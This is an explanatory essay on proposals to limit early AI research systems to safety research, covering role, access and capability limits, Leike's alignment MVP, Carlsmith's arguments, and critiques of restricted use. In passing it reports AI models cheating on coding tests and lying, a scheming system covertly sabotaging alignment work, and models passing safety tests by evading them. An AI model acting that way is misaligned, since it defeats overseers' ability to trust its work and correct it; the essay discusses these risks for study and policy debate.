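# Restricting early AI systems to safety research: the proposals and whether they can be enforced

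## What it means to restrict an AI system to safety research

Some AI safety researchers propose that the first AI systems able to do research should work on making AI safe before, or instead of, anything else. This would be a role restriction, a rule that people may use a capable AI system for only one kind of work, in this case safety research. It would apply first to the companies that build the most advanced models, since they have these systems before anyone else and already use them to develop the next ones.

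Suppose a company has just trained a model that can run machine-learning experiments unaided. Given a researcher's question, it writes the code, starts the training runs, restarts any that crash and reports the results. The company has enough computing power to run 1,000 copies at once. Its safety team wants the copies to look for signs of deception in existing models. The pretraining team, which builds the next model, wants them to find a cheaper way to train it, and the product team wants help shipping new features. Nobody outside the company knows yet that the model exists. The managers have to decide which teams may use it, and for what.

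### Safety research, capability research and internal deployment

Safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, or to show when they do not. Its main part is alignment research, which deals with the goals and habits a system picks up in training. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for example through better training methods or larger training runs.

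Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research, but the daily work is much the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count both kinds of research as AI research and development (AI R&D), which they divide into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A system that can do all four for the pretraining team can do them for the safety team. OpenAI likewise writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A role restriction therefore has to limit how the system uses skills it already has.

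The managers in the example are deciding about internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This stage can last more than a year. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. It finished its speech model Voice Engine in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, and in between it used the prototype for alignment and safety research, among other things. The internal version may also differ from the one customers get, because developers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their strongest systems in house permanently, because automating their own researchers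 could be worth more than selling access. Rules that take effect only at public release would not apply to those systems.

### Capability, access and role

"Restricting" a model can mean limiting what it can do, who may use it, or what they may use it for. Stix and colleagues make much the same distinction between the system, access to it, and its application. The example company could impose any one of these limits without the other two.

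A capability limit changes what the system can do. The company might train the model to lack some skill, or withhold tools and permissions from it. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read resources such as code and data, to write new code, and to execute it. If the company lets the model read and write code but not start training runs, every team can still consult it on any subject. The pretraining team could ask it for a cheaper training method and then test that method itself.

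An access limit determines who may use the system, which could be the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of people such as the leadership. Even a tight limit doesn't ensure that the system is used for safety research. If only twenty members of the pretraining team could use the full model, all of its work would go into making AI more capable. The company must also decide which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) may use the model, because agents can start other agents that a list of approved staff doesn't cover.

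A role limit restricts what an AI system is used for. The company might give every employee access to the full model and all its tools, provided they use it for safety research. An engineer on the pretraining team could then use it to test whether an older model lies about its work, but not to tune the next training run. Because this rule does not make the system less capable, the danger from the system itself remains. In one of the scenarios that most concern Stix and colleagues, a company unknowingly replaces its safety researchers with a scheming AI system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

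In practice, one limit often substitutes for another. Giving only the safety team access to the model works as a role restriction as long as the team does only safety research, but it fails when a member uses the model to help a colleague with other work.

### Three strengths of the restriction

Safety-only use allows no other use at all. Under safety-first use, the company serves safety researchers before everyone else and hands out whatever remains. A reserved share sets aside a fixed part of the AI labour for safety and leaves the rest open. How far these differ depends on how much AI labour the safety team can put to good use, as the 1,000 copies show:

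| Rule | Safety team can use 300 copies | Safety team can use all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only | 300 on safety, 700 idle | 1,000 on safety |
| Safety-first | 300 on safety, 700 on other work | 1,000 on safety |
| Reserved share of 20% | 200 guaranteed for safety, 800 open to all teams | 200 guaranteed for safety, 800 open to all teams |

If safety research gets first claim on an AI system and the safety team can use every available copy, safety-first use has the same effect as safety-only use. A small safety team would leave most of the copies to the pretraining and product teams, so giving it priority would change little.

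A rule that reserves a share of resources for safety research also needs a unit for measuring that share. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on measurements by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company cautions that computing power, the obvious unit, is a poor measure of the total effort because safety research usually needs far less of it than training a frontier model does. A safety team might be unable to use 20 per cent of a developer's chips and still need more than 20 per cent of its researchers' time.

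The distinctive drawback of the safety-only rule is the 700 idle copies, though the chips that would have run them would probably be used for other work. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and the company required researchers to run it in higher-security environments. In the reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. The parallel is partial, because OpenAI restricted where Astra could run but still allowed its use for capability research. Still, it suggests that if a safety-only rule applied to one model, the pretraining team would switch to the next best one. Unless the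 rule also covered the computing power, it would then slow capability research only to the extent that the substitute was worse.

Most researchers who argue for a restriction defend one of the weaker forms. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, for instance, wants a system aligned just well enough to speed up the alignment of more capable ones, but his proposal would allow it to do other work too.

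### Where a restriction could take hold

A company or a government could enforce the rule at five places:

- The system's channels: the company limits what the model can see and the means by which it can act, a practice known as boxing.
- Its training: developers try to produce a model that is good at safety research and poor at other work.
- A filter on requests: software, often a second AI model, reads what users ask for and blocks requests that belong to capability research.
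- Company rules: management decides which projects may use the model, and someone checks that they keep to it.
- Agreements or law: rival companies bind one another, or a state binds them all.

Channels, training and filters can work even when an employee wants to break the rule, but company rules and agreements depend on people who notice a breach and have the power to act on it. For that reason, Stix and colleagues recommend written policies on who may use an internal system and under what conditions, an internal board to oversee deployment decisions, and an internal team to monitor. They also advise combining several measures, on the assumption that each has gaps. They do not propose a role restriction, but their recommendations would support one.

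### What counts as early, and how much AI research models already do

In this debate, an "early" system is one that can speed up AI research substantially but whose work people can still check to some extent. There is nothing to restrict in a weaker system, because it wouldn't help anyone's research much. Restricting a more capable system to safety research would give no assurance, since nobody could tell whether its results were sound. This upper bound can be made more exact using the definition from Chan and colleagues, who hold that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. A system stops being early when people can do neither, even with tools.

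By late 2026 the leading companies' models had passed the lower bound. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were then doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

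The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports newer company estimates of how often agents finish tasks that researchers delegate to them. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the estimated success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

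Anthropic instead measures the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家 explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated each type of work was. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

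Figures on delegated work do not measure how much faster research goes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied that question for 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. A real speed-up still seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

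Models are much weaker at finding new ideas. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts reached 15% of the human-made method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and models may now be contributing more ideas. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

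People at these companies still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so current systems are below the upper bound, though it is harder to say how far below. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an essay that Kahn summarises, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that one of the main ways to check a model's intentions, reading its written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. The companies that could adopt a role restriction therefore already have systems to which it could apply.

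### Where the positions part

- Supporters expect such systems to produce safety research of real value, while sceptics expect them to carry out small tasks well and to contribute little to the hard problems.
- People may or may not be able to tell sound safety research from work that only looks sound, and Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure.
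- Some critics would not rely on AI helpers at all, since a system that needs aligning may have reasons to do the alignment work badly.
- Safety work can also make AI more capable, and researchers disagree about how much of it does and whether anyone can keep the two apart.
- Advocates of wider use think that the restriction would give up too much, and Pachocki, in Kahn's account, sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.
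- It is in dispute whether limits on channels, training or requests can confine a general research skill to one subject.
- A company that adopts the rule may not keep to it once the same model could bring forward its next product.
- A company that does keep to it may fall behind rivals that do not, which makes the restriction depend on agreements or laws that those rivals would have to accept.

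## The case for putting early systems to work on safety first

Supporters of using early AI systems on safety worry that if AI comes to do most of the research that makes AI more capable, while safety research still depends on people, safety research will fall behind. They conclude that the same systems should work on safety as soon as they are good enough to help. Jan Leike gave the idea its best-known form in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives its fullest defence in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) and the essays that accompany it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues criticise the idea in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), but still call it "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

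### Leike's alignment MVP

Start-ups often begin with a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version that is good enough to build on. Leike proposed an MVP for alignment, an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He argued that human researchers may be unable to find a solution that works for every future system, because people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems. They can instead build the MVP, use it to find better methods, and continue from there to a full solution, if one exists.

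Leike argued that a shortage of people was holding back alignment research, which had more ideas and projects than researchers to pursue them. If AI could do parts of the work, an organisation could make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. The AI would have to be more capable than the models of 2022, but it would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would work faster and try more things in parallel.

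An alignment assistant would not have to be fully aligned. It could withhold some of what it knew, provided that it sometimes told researchers something useful. It could also work without the open internet or any contact with the real world, which makes a narrow role seem feasible. An AI system that books travel has to deal with websites, payments and strangers, while an alignment assistant can study a company's own models on the company's own computers. Developers could therefore close most of the channels through which it might do harm and still get useful work from it, though not all of them, because it would need to run code on powerful machines.

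Leike thought that existing techniques might be enough to align such a helper. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Another was recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people give those ratings. Both depend on people being able to recognise good alignment work. He also warned that a very similar system might speed up capability research more than alignment research. As first steps, he suggested using models to write code for experiments and training a language model on alignment research so that people could discuss ideas with it.

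### How AI labour could close the gap

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The target is so high because the work left to people limits the team's total output. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, and people never have to wait for it, the same team gets through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. Automating half the work only doubles the output, while automating 99% multiplies it by 100 and 99.9% by 1,000. OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays per human workday would amount to about a fourfold gain, if an agent's workday is as useful as a person's.

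The other advantage is that a company with one good AI researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, whereas training a person takes years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a small trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could reach. After five more days, the copies had recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work at about $22 an hour. But when Anthropic applied the copies' best method to one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. It had also chosen a problem with a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack. The trial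 is good evidence that AI research labour is fast and cheap, but weaker evidence that its results will carry over.

Leike also told Filan that safety would gain more from automation than capability research would, because far fewer people work on it. That depends on how companies divide the AI labour. Suppose that 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI doubles what each person can do, capability research is still ten times larger. If each side instead gets AI labour equivalent to 1,000 extra researchers, safety research grows elevenfold while capability research only doubles. A company that divides AI labour in proportion to team size will get the first result. To get the second, it has to favour safety deliberately, through a measure such as a reserved share.

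### Whether the helper can be checked and kept modest

More labour is useful only if someone can tell the good results from the bad. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, researchers could ask a model for 100 ideas, or a million, and keep the best. In his 2022 argument, he replied to doubters that if people cannot judge an alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they cannot judge one from a human colleague either, so good human ideas would also have trouble winning acceptance. Carlsmith is more confident about work that people can test with experiments or formal proofs than about arguments they can only think through. Anthropic suggests that checking results could replace thinking of ideas as the main limit on alignment research.

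Filan objected that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, and that a system with all those abilities already sounds dangerous. If people could make it safe, he asked, what would be left for it to solve? Leike answered that nobody knows in what order models will acquire these skills. But developers can test how well a model can lie or copy itself out of the company's computers, he said, and compare that with how much it helps their research.

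Leike also thought the helper could do without long-term goals. Researchers would give it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and then combine the results. In training, people would judge each suggestion on its merits without waiting years to learn whether the whole project had succeeded. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires keeping the whole problem in mind. Leike replied that researchers can put the wider aims into the instructions and still train the model only on the immediate step. That may work for many tasks, but it seems less likely to work for the last few per cent, which include deciding what an aligned system would require.

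An AI that helps with alignment research would have to reason about some dangerous subjects, including computer security and human psychology. Carlsmith grants that this makes alignment research riskier to give to AI than narrower scientific work. But the internet text that models train on already covers these subjects, and he thinks the additional risk is worth taking.

Carlsmith has a more general argument for building the helper first. If people could align a superintelligence without AI assistance, they could also align a weaker system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, because that is no harder. Building the helper first is therefore feasible whenever people could succeed unaided, and it may be feasible even when they couldn't. It should also be quicker, provided that the helper is much easier to align than a superintelligence. He expects that it is, but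 acknowledges that this is open to dispute. If nearly all the difficulty lies in making the helper trustworthy, building it first saves little time.

### Superalignment and its successors

OpenAI built the idea into its alignment plan in 2022. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls this a "meta plan" because it left future AI systems to find the solution. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a research team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a very large scale.

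The programme had three steps for aligning that first researcher. The team would develop a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, using AI systems to help with evaluation and studying how models trained on checkable tasks behave on uncheckable ones. It would then validate the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

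Leike told Filan that OpenAI expected the first automated researcher to start by working out how to align the next version of itself, not to align a superintelligence alone. The next version would be more capable and would help align the one after it. Eventually a system might be able to do very different research, perhaps leading to training methods with mathematical guarantees. This scheme is attractive because nobody has to align a system vastly more capable than its overseers in a single step.

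One link in such a chain now has some experimental support. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and brought the stronger model's alignment scores close to those of Anthropic's production models. The best solution used about 2,000 training examples. But Anthropic already had tests for the failures and well-aligned models to compare with, and a helper aligning the first system of a new kind would have neither.

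Leike later moved to Anthropic and continued working on automated alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he looks back on his earlier optimism. In 2022 nobody could be sure that models would stay aligned under heavy reinforcement learning, since some theories predicted that it would make them deceptive. Early models trained this way did show warning signs, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tests and OpenAI's o3 often lying. He nevertheless thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable, but Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done."

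### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith calls the general strategy of using AI labour to deal with the alignment problem "AI for AI safety". He pictures a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, safe AI systems help make the next, more capable systems safe to use, and those systems then add to the safety work. People lose control if the capability loop runs too far ahead. They can prevent this by speeding up the safety loop, slowing down the capability loop, or both.

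Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, like many of its competitors, is already pursuing "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design and build their successors with little human intervention. This is why Carlsmith dismisses the complaint that researchers are asking AI to do their "alignment homework". He notes that people rarely say this about using AI for coding or cancer research, and that if companies automate capability research, safety research done without AI will probably be too slow.

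His idea of safety work is broader than alignment research. It includes securing the world's computers against a rogue AI system, watching for signs of one, and building tools that would let countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. A rule limiting early systems to alignment research would therefore exclude some of the work he wants them to do.

Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, when systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If the world can slow down for only a limited time, it gains most by slowing down then, because AI labour can use the extra time to improve safety. He is not sure that the sweet spot exists, or that it will last long enough to matter. He understands why people distrust a plan to race towards danger and brake at the last moment, and he acknowledges that earlier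 slowdowns could make later ones easier by giving governments practice.

### Why restraint and AI labour need each other

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that even if AI systems do all the alignment research, the amount of time they have still matters. A thousand copies of a system can run a thousand experiments at once, but they cannot design an experiment that depends on results they don't have yet. A company might build an AI system that is excellent at alignment research and then release a dangerous successor before that system had finished its work.

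Restraint in AI development will probably not last, which is a reason to use AI labour for safety research while it does. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. Carlsmith thinks an agreement to limit computing power could hold for at least a few years, but he doubts it could hold for decades, because secret work on algorithms is so hard to detect. A pause of a few years would be too short for safety research that would take humans decades, but it might be long enough if AI systems could do the same research many times faster.

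The harms of delay support the same conclusion. While people wait for safe superintelligence, they continue to die of causes that it might have prevented, and civilisation remains exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the first risk at about 0.75% a year for each person and the second at about 0.1% a year for civilisation. On a simple model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than that year's background risk, which is between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which risk one counts. Carlsmith expects the first years of a pause to achieve that easily. Delay remains worthwhile for longer if more safety research gets done each year, so advocates of a pause have a reason to want AI systems to help with that research.

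Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate a long pause, would instead use the time to raise human intelligence and let the enhanced people solve alignment. Carlsmith estimates that most biological methods would need more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop them, produce the enhanced people, and wait for those people to do the work. Copying human minds into computers could remove that last wait, but he thinks the technology is still far off and AI systems that can do alignment research will probably arrive sooner.

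A pause has to make an exception for safety research, because a ban on all capable AI systems would include the ones that could help with that research. Carlsmith wants the rules to give safety researchers access to capable models and enough computing power to run them in large numbers. He also wants the rules to specify what developers must show before they may build the next generation.

Carlsmith does not think competition rules out such an agreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human extinction if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk by 40 points, and winning may not be worth that. In that case, each side wants to hold back provided the other does. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which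 each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Mutual restraint breaks down, however, if one side does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith also worries that enforcing restraint could concentrate power or make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states, though he still thinks restraint is worth serious effort.

A role restriction would combine the two halves of his argument by moving AI labour from the capability loop to the safety loop. This would speed up the safety loop and, unless another model took over the capability work, slow the capability loop.

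### What a strict rule would add

Hardly anyone defends restricting early AI systems to safety work alone. Leike does not, and Carlsmith wants harmless applications of AI to continue even during a period of restraint. The closest thing to a defence is a reader's comment on the 2023 online essay *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) The commenter called any use of the first AGIs that does not improve alignment or security "a kind of misuse", because it uses the time left before misaligned superintelligence for something else. The commenter also warned against rules that would let companies build such systems but not use them for safety.

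This argument about lost time does not by itself justify a strict rule limiting early systems to safety research. If a company has 1,000 copies and its safety team can use only 300, assigning the other 700 to cancer research takes nothing away from safety, but assigning them to the next model does, because it brings the danger closer. The argument therefore supports giving safety research priority in the use of AI labour and keeping the remaining copies off capability research. Banning the cancer research as well would have to be justified by other advantages.

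One advantage of restricting early systems to safety research is freedom from commercial pressure. Researchers call the performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer the "alignment tax". As Leike told Filan, a chatbot that is better aligned but less capable will struggle against its competitors, whereas a system that does alignment research "doesn't have to compete in the market". Its developer can train it on small steps that people can check, even if rewarding only final results would make it more capable. A company that also sold the model would lose some of that freedom, because every loss of performance would drive customers away. Under a safety-first rule, the pressure would return once the model could be used for products.

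A strict rule would also leave fewer people and tasks to monitor. Reviewers might be able to read a good part of the requests from a safety team of 50, which would be impossible with millions of customers. The system would be easier to align too, since developers would have to make it reliable only at alignment research. Leike contrasted this with superintelligence, which would have to behave well across every kind of task.

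Finally, a safety-only rule would be simple to state. Any customer account or product feature that runs on the model would plainly breach it. By contrast, a safety-first rule requires someone to decide when the safety team has had enough use of the model, and a reserved share has to be measured. The safety-only rule would be much less clear if the safety team asked the model for a cheaper way to run its training experiments, because the pretraining team could use the answer too.

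## The case for wider use

Two groups reject safety-only use, for largely unrelated reasons. Some developers and planners want safety work done alongside other uses because they think a company needs capable models, customers and income to do useful safety work. Other critics, mostly researchers and policy writers, worry about the power of whoever decides what a model is for. Hardly anyone in either group objects to using AI for safety research.

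### Clymer's plan: scale first, then consider slowing

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for Magma, a hypothetical company whose models are within a few months of the best in the world. Magma's only goal is to prevent extreme catastrophes, in which AI systems or the people controlling them overpower democratic governments. Clymer assumes that AI could automate AI research within three years and that vastly superhuman systems might follow within another year.

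Magma would begin by making its models more capable about as fast as it can. It would put some resources into safety, but not enough to slow its progress by more than about 5%. This phase would last until AI agents made the software side of AI research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Clymer calls the figure fairly arbitrary and expects overall AI progress to speed up less, perhaps 1.5 times.

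The plan is based on weighing what Magma gains by scaling against what it loses. A more capable model does better research and demonstrates danger more convincingly. It also lets Magma study systems closer to the ones that will matter. Success attracts investment, which buys chips, and gives the company more influence over governments, the industry and the public. But the model itself may be dangerous, and building it pressures rivals to hurry. It also makes Magma's warnings less believable and uses computing power that could have gone to safety.

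Clymer thinks wider use has few downsides at first, because early systems cannot do much extreme harm and rivals probably wouldn't slow down if Magma did. The case for it weakens later, as models become more dangerous and governments more willing to act, which makes credible warnings more useful. Further capability also helps Magma less by then, because a smarter model does not quickly bring more chips or influence, and weak safety methods limit how much of the model's work the company can rely on.

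During the fast phase, Magma would put most of its safety budget into preparation. It would publicise the risks, start building much stronger security, and work out how to get trustworthy safety research from AI agents. Clymer expects most safety progress to come in a short burst near the end. If AI made research ten times as fast, eight months would yield more than six years of work at the old pace. A company would waste much of that work if it had not already worked out how to judge the results.

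Clymer holds only weak views about what Magma should do once past the threefold mark. On these views, Magma should join a coordinated pause whenever one looks possible. If none does, and Magma is level with the leaders, it should stay in the race and aim to hand its research over to trustworthy AI systems. If it is falling behind, it should spend far more on safety while it still has some influence, and perhaps stop improving its models altogether. Stopping would bring Magma close to safety-only use, and would restrict its chips and staff as well as its models.

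Supporters of putting safety first can accept much of this and still question whether Magma would notice when to change course. METR's central estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving is above the 1.5 that Clymer associates with the end of the fast phase. The estimate is uncertain and doesn't measure quite the same thing, but at least one company may already have reached the point at which Clymer thinks it should consider slowing. After years of scaling as fast as possible, such a company has investors and customers who expect the next model, which makes slowing down harder than it would have been at the start.

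### Bowman on why companies cannot count on waiting

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman, starts with a company that is about to have early AGI and does not know how to be sure it is aligned. Ideally, Bowman writes, developers would understand alignment well enough to tell whether training that appears to have worked really has, but getting there could take many years. Bowman argues that developers "can't count on being able to wait that long" before using these systems, because there is little regulation, the industry is competitive, and powerful AI could do a great deal of good in safety research and elsewhere.

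Bowman therefore proposes to manage without that understanding. The company would build half a dozen or so largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers might examine the model's internal workings or try to provoke it into misbehaving. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Anthropic did this on a small scale when partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and its changes to the training partly fixed the problem. Once the warnings stopped, the company would release the model to its own researchers and to outside users, and keep monitoring it.

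This is a good argument against waiting for a full theory of alignment. It is much weaker against a role restriction, because a company with a safety-only rule can start using the system on safety research as soon as the tests allow. Bowman's reasons are relevant to the decision to keep the system from customers and other teams, but two of them, weak regulation and competition, are conditions that people could change, and some companies now say they want to. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for an option to slow AI development. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* (2026), OpenAI soon afterwards proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed.

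Bowman also admits that aligning a model may turn out to be slow and expensive, in which case the plan works only if competitors and regulators give the developer enough time. Repeated attempts carry the risk that a model passes the tests because training has selected for one that evades them. Bowman thinks a company with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but one with only two or three could go wrong after a handful of attempts. A developer in a hurry to sell the model is more likely to have too few tests, which is a reason to give the safety team a period with the model before anyone else.

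### Whether a minority share is enough

A company that allows other uses from the start may still worry that safety work will fall behind. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that a small share of the company's resources may be enough to prevent this. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment research both now and when it has human-level AI systems. More capable models are harder to align, but the same 5% will then pay for more capable researchers, so alignment research might keep pace.

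Greenblatt also expects AI labour to help safety research more than capability research. Safety research is relatively short of labour, while capability researchers are more often held up by a lack of computing power for experiments. In principle, people or AI systems could do a large part of alignment research by theory alone, which is much harder in capability research. Safety work might also end if someone found a solution that held for every later model, whereas capability researchers can always look for a better algorithm.

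AI labour also needs computing power, because every copy of a model runs on chips. Greenblatt's argument still holds in a modified form. A safety team could use most of its chips to run AI researchers, while a pretraining team would need many of its chips for experiments, so a safety team with 5% of the chips could supply more than 5% of the research labour. The argument is weaker where human attention is the scarce resource. If people have to check every result, extra copies of the model mostly lengthen the queue of results waiting to be checked.

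Greenblatt does not recommend 5% as the right amount. He guesses that the chance of success keeps rising as alignment gets more resources. He also thinks that pausing for even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, though he considers such a pause unlikely. His argument is somewhat reassuring for a company that can reserve only a small share for safety, but it doesn't justify keeping the share small.

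Wider use also brings in income. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months of broad availability, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government limits on releases, but a company that reserved its best model for safety research would lose the same income, and with it some of the money for chips and safety staff.

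A safety-first rule would cost less than that because it only delays sales. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models (models that anyone can download and modify), estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects, 2026) that Anthropic finished training Claude Fable 5 at least two months before releasing it. It was still the best public model by a wide margin when it came out, so the company could have given its safety team those two months without losing its place in the market. Under a safety-only rule, Anthropic would never have sold the model and would have had to rely on income from older ones.

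### Who decides what a model is for

The other objection to restricting use is that any role restriction gives somebody the power to decide which research a model may assist. The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 provoked this objection. Anthropic's own researchers used the model to help build new ones, but the company kept customers from using it for frontier AI development. At first it secretly weakened some answers, and after an outcry it openly passed such requests to an older model instead. This rule was very different from safety-only use, since it left Anthropic free to do capability research.

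Lambert objected that Anthropic had presented a way of protecting its lead as a safety measure. After the company backed down on secrecy, he argued more broadly in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that science cannot advance inside a single company, because it progresses when independent researchers test one another's ideas. This argument also applies to safety research. If a company's AI system reports that a new training method removes deception, and only the company's staff may use the system, outsiders will struggle to repeat the work, and the staff have an interest in believing the result.

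Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) quotes critics who feared that the restrictions would hamper academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. Lambert wanted Anthropic to give academics and people at non-profits access without the safeguards. A supporter of role restrictions could accept much of this, because a rule about what people use a system for need not exclude qualified outsiders. Carlsmith, too, wants safety researchers to have access to capable models during a pause. But Lambert builds models as well as studying them, and a safety-only rule would exclude his model-building.

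*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a related complaint from Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. Neyshabur warned that the limits would also hold back people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. A safety-only rule would restrict such researchers even more than Anthropic's limits did. Safety-first use could let them use the system once the safety team had what it needed.

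Lambert does not think any private company will keep sole control of such a powerful technology. After Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense earlier in 2026, he expected governments to want AI either under their own control or open to everyone, and he considers an open ecosystem much safer. But a role restriction could not be enforced in an open ecosystem, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it has no practical way to stop people from using them for capability research.

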